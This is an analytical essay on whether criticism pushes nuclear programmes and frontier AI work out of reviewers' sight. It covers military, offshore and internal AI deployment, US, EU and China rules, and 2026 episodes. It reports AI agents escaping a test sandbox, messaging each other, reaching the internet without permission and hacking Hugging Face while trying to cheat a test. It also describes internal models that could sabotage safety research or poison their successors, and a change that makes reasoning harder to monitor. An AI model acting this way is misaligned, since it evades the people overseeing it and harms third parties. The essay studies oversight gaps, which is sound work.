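By 19 November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant during the previous quarter, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*. The IAEA can't account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. It also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, according to Outlook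 India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

Iranian officials blame the attacks for the lack of inspections and want an agreed protocol for inspections in wartime, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). A deputy foreign minister also made inspectors' access to the damaged sites conditional on a permanent end to the war, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and point out that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's argument is self-serving but has some merit, because a government that tells inspectors where its uranium is may reasonably fear that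 its enemies will find out.

Criticism has had some effect too. Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, when the Board censured it. It announced a new enrichment site on the day of the Board's June 2025 resolution, before the bombing, and ended the Cairo agreement on the day of the November resolution. But Iran did all of this openly, so it was backlash rather than a switch to hidden violations. Until the bombing, inspectors could still visit the main enrichment plants and verify the uranium stockpile. The far greater loss of access at those sites dates from the attacks.

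The IAEA's loss of access doesn't prove that Iran is doing hidden work. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, but has not found that Iran did so. In October 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. That doesn't show whether Iran is working at undeclared sites. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can drive a weapons programme underground while giving a false sense of security.

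### When secret weapons work pays

Soviet officials could pass off weapons laboratories as part of a real pharmaceutical industry, and Iraq could enrich uranium in buildings that looked like ordinary factories. A large nuclear explosion has no comparable disguise, which helps to explain why the three original parties to the test ban gave up atmospheric testing for good.

The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and in the 1980s the IAEA normally checked only the nuclear material that governments declared. Iraq could therefore satisfy inspectors at one site while violating its commitments at another. Iran is a less certain case, because outsiders know that inspection has collapsed but not whether the government is secretly pursuing weapons.

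In all these cases the government also attached great military value to the activity, or at least to keeping the option open. A government that values an activity highly will devote more resources to secrecy and risk heavier penalties if outsiders find out. Pressure can still work on such a government, though famous cases of cheating may make it seem less effective than it is. Taiwan had an obvious military reason to want nuclear weapons and was secretly working toward them. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist and CIA informant, left for the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. Taiwan depended on American arms and protection, so refusing would have been too dangerous. Pasechnik gave Western governments similar inside evidence about Biopreparat, but they had no comparable leverage over the Soviet military.

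## Where frontier AI work is already out of reviewers' sight

Outsiders know frontier AI mainly through the products that companies sell. The same models, and sometimes more capable ones, also run on classified military networks, in data centres abroad and inside the companies that built them, where reviewers have little or no access. Most of this work is lawful, and reviewers' limited access doesn't show that anyone moved it there to avoid criticism. But these places affect how easily a developer could switch from visible violations to hidden ones. A company that already runs its best model in-house needs no new buildings or staff to keep more of its work there, although it loses sales by not releasing the model.

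### Military and classified work

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion, in Article 2(3), holds whether a ministry or a private contractor runs the system. Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, the Act still covers a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system that is put to other uses, such as a police force using it against ordinary crime. But the EU's AI regulators never review a version built only for a defence ministry.

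The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence entirely. Governments also don't have to apply it when protecting their national security, on the understanding that they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

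Both texts therefore leave military AI to national authorities. In the United States, the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's Claude models had been available on secret networks since late 2024 through the software company Palantir. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

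Former officials and contractors have anonymously described some of the uses to the BBC. Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Brazilian summary of the BBC's reporting, says analysts working with Maven, a Palantir system that organises intelligence, fed satellite images and drone footage into language models. The models helped to identify targets and wrote summaries for commanders. Claude did some of this work, including for operations related to Iran, until the Pentagon stopped using it after a dispute over limits on military use. By then the Pentagon had contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

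The Pentagon also has a general portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT were added in August 2026. A headline about the military adopting a chatbot may therefore refer to office work or to targeting.

Some members of Congress, along with officials and company staff who hold security clearances, can see what happens on the classified networks. The public depends on what the government and the companies choose to say. In July 2026 OpenAI stated that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders cannot check whether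 the military keeps to these terms.

Even unclassified paperwork can be hard to get. The news site The Intercept had to sue for the contract records used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), the same lawsuit revealed that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". How often a model refuses instructions is among the things outside evaluators most want to measure.

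Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar con videos* (2026), summarising a Wired investigation, describes Tradewinds, a Pentagon purchasing route that is closed to the public. A company submits a video of up to five minutes, and if a panel accepts it, the product goes on a marketplace that only people with government or military email addresses can enter. Buyers can then skip many of the usual competition rules and commit up to $500 million to a single special agreement without notifying Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all take part, but none has confirmed whether it won its current contracts this way.

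### What government evaluators can examine

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test frontier models only when companies let them, but their access can go well beyond what customers get. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways to defeat the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

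These evaluators may not publish everything they find. Full details of a working attack would help criminals, and a body that depends on voluntary access has reason to respect a company's wishes for confidentiality. An executive order of June 2026 created another voluntary testing scheme, run by the National Security Agency. An intelligence agency can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of real cyberattacks, but it seldom publishes its findings. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that in August 2026 officials and companies were working on safety measures that they kept secret, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy.

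The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and, if these are insufficient, to evaluate a model. These powers don't cover systems that only a military uses.

### Military use in China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they cover neither military use nor a company's internal use.

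Foreign researchers studying China's military AI rely mostly on procurement notices, patents and academic papers. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version of Meta's freely downloadable Llama model to process military intelligence. A year later, Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed 2,857 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that many suppliers were private firms rather than state-owned arms makers.

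These records show what military units wanted to buy or were prepared to write about, but not whether a system worked or how widely the armed forces use it. Secret purchases don't appear in them.

### Computing power and developers abroad

Commentators use "offshore AI" for at least three arrangements, which hide different things.

A company can put its computers in another country. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. American export officials therefore know much more about where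 those chips are than about which models run on them.

An American developer that uses a foreign site is still subject to American state law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a sufficiently large model, regardless of where the computers are. A foreign site mainly affects physical access, since a California inspector has no right to enter a building in Abu Dhabi.

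In the second arrangement, a foreign company rents computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, trained a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips and carried the results home. It later reported that an Indonesian data centre with about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips served a Shanghai AI company. American controls at the time restricted sales of such chips to China but generally allowed Chinese firms to rent them in other countries. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote use.

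The data centre's owner knows how much computing power a tenant uses and may know who the tenant is, but doesn't necessarily know what the tenant is training. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting or trans-shipping advanced American AI chips to give advance notice. The requirement doesn't cover a model that leaves the country on a hard drive or over the internet.

Finally, a developer can move its legal home. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. It is a weak precedent for frontier development because it built its product largely on other companies' models, and there is no well-documented case of a leading frontier developer making a similar move. Moving also wouldn't necessarily exempt a developer from EU or New York law. The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market,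 wherever it is based. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the location of the headquarters alone doesn't determine whether the law applies. A developer that neither sold nor operated its models in these places could escape both laws.

### Why a model matters before release

Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff use a model for real work, whether or not the public ever gets access. It requires no foreign building or military customer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives several reasons why this can be riskier than releasing the same model publicly.

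Employees at AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions of models, which developers haven't trained to refuse harmful requests. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as access to confidential code or the ability to start training runs. With these permissions, it can alter the software that the company's next model depends on.

Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code or poison the training data of its successors. Companies already use their models internally. Anthropic has disclosed that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and that staff reported becoming about four times as productive with it on average. Outsiders cannot readily confirm that figure.

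A released model also produces evidence that its maker doesn't control, because customers complain and academics and rival companies test it. An internal model produces no such evidence. Kwon and Casper limit the term "internal deployment" to systems that only the developer can use, while Charnock and colleagues also include released models that do privileged work inside the company. The broader definition seems better for judging risk, since outsiders who test the public version of a model learn little about what a copy with access to the company's servers might do.

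In October 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders an unusual view of an unreleased model's abilities. Alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the model. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the company warned that the others could contain errors.

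Mathematicians can judge these results without the model, but the manuscripts don't show how many attempts failed, the computing cost, or whether the same system is equally good at breaking into computers. OpenAI also decided whether to publish them. Outsiders had learned even less about another unreleased OpenAI model, which took part in a hacking incident that summer. The company called it only an "even more capable pre-release model", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

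### What American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before such a company deploys a model, it must publish a report with its risk assessments. But the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the company doesn't have to publish the report while only its own staff use the model. Letting an outside evaluator test the model doesn't count as deployment either.

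Under the law's separate rules for internal use, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff who need them may read them. An earlier version of the law required developers to disclose their internal-use assessments publicly, but a California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed this requirement.

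Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in this arrangement. The law doesn't define "extensively". The Office receives a summary without the underlying test results and cannot independently check it. Developers also decide which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and then adjusts it every day through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, even though no single change seemed worth reporting.

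Incident reports fill only part of the gap. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. If an internal model broke into another company's servers and caused $10 million in damage but hurt nobody, the developer would apparently not have to report it unless such deception was involved. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer need not assess the dangers of lawful military use.

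In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and said the full extent of its violations was unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problems and had published detailed reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with duties that closely resemble California's. Large developers must summarise their internal-use assessments every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They have 72 hours to report a critical incident. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the public can't use records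 law to see the incident reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

On 10 November 2026, New York opened the portal where large developers must register and launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems independently. A week later the attorney general created a unit to lead enforcement, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports. Officials will learn from registration which companies the law covers, but not which models those companies use internally.

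Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, plus independent compliance audits. An auditor could compare a company's statements about internal models with what its staff do, which no official in California or New York is required to do. How much the audits reveal will depend on how specific the company's safety framework is and how much of the findings becomes public.

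### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a provider places a model on the market. It is unsettled whether a model that never leaves the company can count as placed on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still fall under the Act.

Kwon and Casper explain that under the Act, a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use". Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research assistant is exempt. The AI Office could reply that a model that writes the code for the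 next commercial model is essential to that product.

Even if the Act does apply, the AI Office receives much less information about an internal model than about a released one. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice submit a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks when they bring it to market. For a purely internal model, the Office mainly sees the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. The detailed reports must describe how the company has used the model to develop or check other models, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what to disclose about this.

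The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq to the 29th. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By then the AI Office had briefed an advisory forum on the automation of AI research, so it was at least following the main use of internal models.

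### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The promise therefore covers models that nobody outside the companies has used, and in this respect the accord is broader than California's public reporting rules.

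Under the accord, each company will run technical controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up a committee of independent directors to receive the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

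The auditors' task is to judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could answer yes even if the controls were too weak for the company's model. The findings go to the directors, and the four commitments don't oblige a company to publish them or send them to the government.

| Channel | Present reviewer | Reporting duty | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified use in the US | Officials and company staff with clearances; some members of Congress | Mostly within government | What the models do, and whether the military keeps to contract limits |
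| Military use in China | Chinese authorities | None visible to outsiders | Any use that tenders, patents and papers don't mention |
| Data centres abroad | Operator, host government and US export officials | Conditions attached to chip exports | Which models run on the chips |
| Rented computing power | Owner of the data centre | Mainly on shipments of chips | What the tenant trains, and for whom |
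| Development in another jurisdiction | Regulators there and wherever the developer sells | Varies by country and market | Models that never reach a regulated market |
| Internal deployment, US states | California's emergency office; New York's AI office from January 2027; auditors under Illinois law | Confidential summaries, usually every three months; serious incidents | Test results behind the summaries, and the models' permissions |
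| Internal deployment, EU | AI Office | Safety framework and serious incidents; detailed report once on the market | Abilities of models that may never reach the market |
| Internal deployment, White House accord | Outside auditor and a board committee | To the board only | What auditors examine and find |

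## Has criticism pushed AI developers and governments toward secrecy?

Criticism of AI developers grew sharply in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers. If criticism pushes AI work into secrecy, some sign of it should have appeared by now. A few signs have appeared, but no episode so far meets all the conditions for a switch to secrecy, and most have a better explanation.

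### What a switch would look like

If criticism made a developer more secretive, the criticism must have come before the change, and visible activity must have fallen while hidden activity rose. The change should be greatest at the companies critics singled out. No other cause, such as a security risk or a shortage of chips, should explain it equally well.

One could test this by comparing how long developers use models internally before releasing them. Suppose this period grows from three months to seven at a heavily criticised company and from three to five at the others. Two of the four extra months would then be common to the whole industry, and only the other two might be a response to criticism. But companies seldom publish these dates, and there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company could produce the whole difference. For now we have only single episodes to judge,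 as with the historical cases, by their timing and by what the people involved seem to have wanted.

A developer can also decide how widely to release a model separately from how much to disclose about it. It may keep a model in-house but publish a long account of its abilities and failures, or sell a model to millions of people and refuse to explain how it works. Critics who want more caution may be glad when a company withholds a model, but they can no longer judge how cautious the company is if it also stops telling outsiders what the model can do.

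### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Some of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

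| Event | Date | Public account |
|---|---|---|
| An agent first leaves a message for other agents | 12 May | 26 August, from OpenAI |
| An agent first reaches the internet without permission | 26 May | 26 August, from OpenAI |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in | 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |

OpenAI admitted its role within a day of discovering it. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The episode therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed a break-in that nobody else had noticed.

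The public learned about the events of May three months later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and that the company let the evaluation run. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the messages. If so, the delay was mostly due to poor communication inside the company.

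OpenAI was already training the research model in May, so the outcry over the attack can't be the reason the model was internal. Haste explains the poor safeguards better than a wish to hide does. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the models weren't properly monitored during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

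After the attack, OpenAI disclosed more. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for greater transparency on 23 July. Five weeks later, OpenAI published a technical report that included warning signs it had missed and its agents' access to other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activities, according to a Russian summary of the Guardian's reporting.

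Australia's government received late notice that OpenAI's agents had breached its Medicare portal. OpenAI may have concealed the breach, or it may still have been working through old logs. We can't tell which without knowing when its staff first recognised the breach. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general counts 80 incidents involving a loss of control. As with recorded disappearances, a count that rises after investigators arrive doesn't prove that conduct got worse.

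OpenAI also says that it cut back its hidden work by quarantining the research model and delaying large training runs. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run, which ended on 28 August. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September. A switch to secrecy would have increased internal work, so these pauses are evidence against one if they happened as described, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word that they did. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* summarises essays in which Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, said that their companies had slowed internal development. Outsiders have only the companies' word for those claims too.

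The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a switch. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. The company thus cancelled a public release but continued related work internally, weeks after the worst publicity in its history.

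But hidden work has to increase, not merely continue, to count as a switch, and OpenAI would probably have kept training the base model even if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra. The failed tests are also a good reason not to release a model. If bad publicity made OpenAI take such results more seriously, it had the effect the critics wanted. It would be different if OpenAI's staff had begun using GPT-6.1 Astra for sensitive work inside the company after judging it too unreliable for customers, but no public evidence shows that they did.

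### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The firings are the best evidence that the company became more closed, though they concern staff rather than models. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

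The other two say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their firing. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang says it objected to her opening an executive's email. OpenAI maintains that all three mishandled sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising concerns.

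The sequence of events suggests that trade secrets mattered a good deal. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says that a news site published a story on 1 September about a new technique in the Astra model, and that OpenAI then began a leak investigation. Security officers examined the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's inquiry. All four deny leaking. A company would probably investigate a leak about the design of its best model even if nobody had criticised its safety.

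Whatever the reason, staff may now be more reluctant to talk to reviewers. Korbak says former colleagues are afraid to speak to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and he is in a dispute with the company, but the fear is easy to believe. If he is right, OpenAI published more official reports while its staff talked less freely to outsiders. That would resemble a switch, because a company chooses what goes into its own reports but has much less control over what an unhappy engineer tells an auditor.

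In their open letter, the three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access. OpenAI has not ended that work, and in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Whether it has restricted access is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

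The leaked technique raises a separate problem because it may make models' reasoning harder for people to follow. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI changed its models so that they can compute for longer before writing each piece of their "chain of thought", the running notes in which a model works through a problem. This seems to make the models more capable. The change is not a response to critics, since OpenAI's own staff would also be less able to see the reasoning, and better performance is reason enough to make it.

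### Models held back for security

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In September, OpenAI placed narrower restrictions on GPT-6 Astra. Paying customers could use the model, but the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers could use its full abilities. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk.

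Security concerns explain these decisions fairly well. Both companies drew attention to the very abilities that alarmed people, whereas a company trying to escape criticism would have kept quiet about them. OpenAI also restricted mainly the dangerous features and left the rest available. In Anthropic's case, the timing also counts against criticism as the motive, since Mythos Preview came out three months before the Hugging Face attack.

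The companies also had commercial reasons. A model that is too dangerous to sell is good publicity for its maker, and withholding it keeps rivals from copying it. American developers have been trying to stop Chinese companies from "distilling" their models, which means questioning a model repeatedly and training another one on the answers. These motives are a reason to doubt that safety was the only consideration, but they don't depend on outside criticism either.

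The security explanation for a company's restrictions would be weaker if the company kept them after attackers had equally good tools elsewhere. It would also be weaker if the company stopped publishing test results for the restricted features, because it would then be withholding information as well as the features.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 3 March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, barring its products from defence contracts, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department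 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic challenged both decisions and won one case. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that on 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the first designation "unlawful retaliation". In her view, the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that she left the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier.

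On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found no connection with Anthropic's public advocacy and concluded that the government had acted because the company refused a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The government had presented evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the law applied only to suppliers with malicious intent. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

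Anthropic's refusal to allow some uses of Claude probably moved much of the Pentagon's work to other suppliers. Google, xAI and OpenAI already had contracts when the Pentagon stopped using Claude, and it still needed intelligence analysis. But a contract with another supplier doesn't prove that its model took over every task Claude did, let alone the uses Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says its contracts contain similar limits. If the military respects them, Anthropic's limits remain partly in force despite the change of supplier; otherwise, the refusal achieved little beyond ending Anthropic's involvement.

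The dispute did not make the work more secret, because Claude was already running on classified networks. It brought some of the work into the open, since the court records describe particular refusals and disagreements. The pressure also came from the government, which wanted fewer limits, not from critics who wanted more. Any effect on secrecy would come later. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals court's ruling may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. The next company that disagrees with the department might then object privately or accept its terms.

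### Chinese training abroad

Chinese developers have moved a lot of work to places where it is harder to see. Since the United States last tightened its chip restrictions in 2024, they have built sophisticated operations for training models in other countries, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth.

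Companies rented servers in Malaysia because a trade restriction kept them from buying enough advanced chips at home, which fits the order of events. If foreign criticism had been the reason, we would expect the most criticised developers, including American ones, to have moved first. Large Chinese companies that still have plenty of chips would also have had as much reason to leave as those without. Criticism may have contributed indirectly by helping to persuade Congress and the Commerce Department to restrict chips, though American officials also had military and economic reasons.

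Like some of the weapons treaties, the restrictions closed one route but left a lawful alternative, renting, and an unlawful one, smuggling. In late 2026 the Commerce Department made remote access much harder, and Nvidia began tracking where its chips are. Alibaba now expects to train more of its models on chips it designs itself. Middlemen may offer Chinese companies computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan instead of Malaysia.

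American officials may know less about Chinese companies' AI training if it moves from overseas data centres to China. They can ask a Malaysian data centre for its customer records, but they have no such access to Alibaba's own buildings in China. Total training may still fall, since Tencent's president has warned that the training of its models will slow. In that case, training in China would only partly replace the training lost overseas.

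### Would a pause drive AI work underground?

The best-known form of this argument is about a pause in AI development. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) gives three reasons why a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. First, safety researchers could test their ideas only on models at GPT-4's level or below. Second, a sudden jump in capability would become more likely, which might concentrate power in whoever controlled the few most advanced systems. Third, research on making AI more capable would move underground and to countries with looser rules.

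These dangers would reinforce one another. If careful companies obeyed the pause and careless ones hid their work, the careless ones would gain on them, and safety researchers would be studying models that were no longer the most advanced. Some opponents of a pause add that governments would exempt national security. Military programmes, which have far more practice at keeping secrets, would then eventually overtake commercial ones.

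In *Mitigating pause failures*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, accepts that a ban might lead a rogue actor to build AI in secret, and that it would be bad if such an actor were the first to create superintelligence. It proposes an international treaty backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. If every country joined, developers would have no lawful place to move to. PauseAI also proposes tracking sales of the chips used for training, so that inspectors could find large projects.

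Chip tracking would narrow the detection gap, the most important factor in the switching model. Threatening force is riskier because it could drive programmes into hiding, as the bombing of Osirak did in Iraq.

Belrose's essay claims that an effective pause on AI would need something close to a world government. A commenter replied that the world has mostly contained nuclear weapons without one. That is a fair answer about enforcing limits, but the comparison is less reassuring about secrecy, given what Iraq and the Soviet Union managed to hide and that software is easier to copy than enriched uranium.

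Another reply is that a country outside the pause would probably advance more slowly on its own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They distil American models, copy proven methods and read about promising techniques. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. The same reasoning should apply to an underground project, which would have few published advances to follow if everyone else had stopped.

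In one of ChinaTalk's two scenarios, American companies keep building models but delay each release by six months. Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the American lead might hold or grow. The most advanced models would also stay inside the companies that made them for six more months. The delay may be sensible if the companies use it for testing, but without outside access during those months, it would widen the gap between what developers can do and what the public knows.

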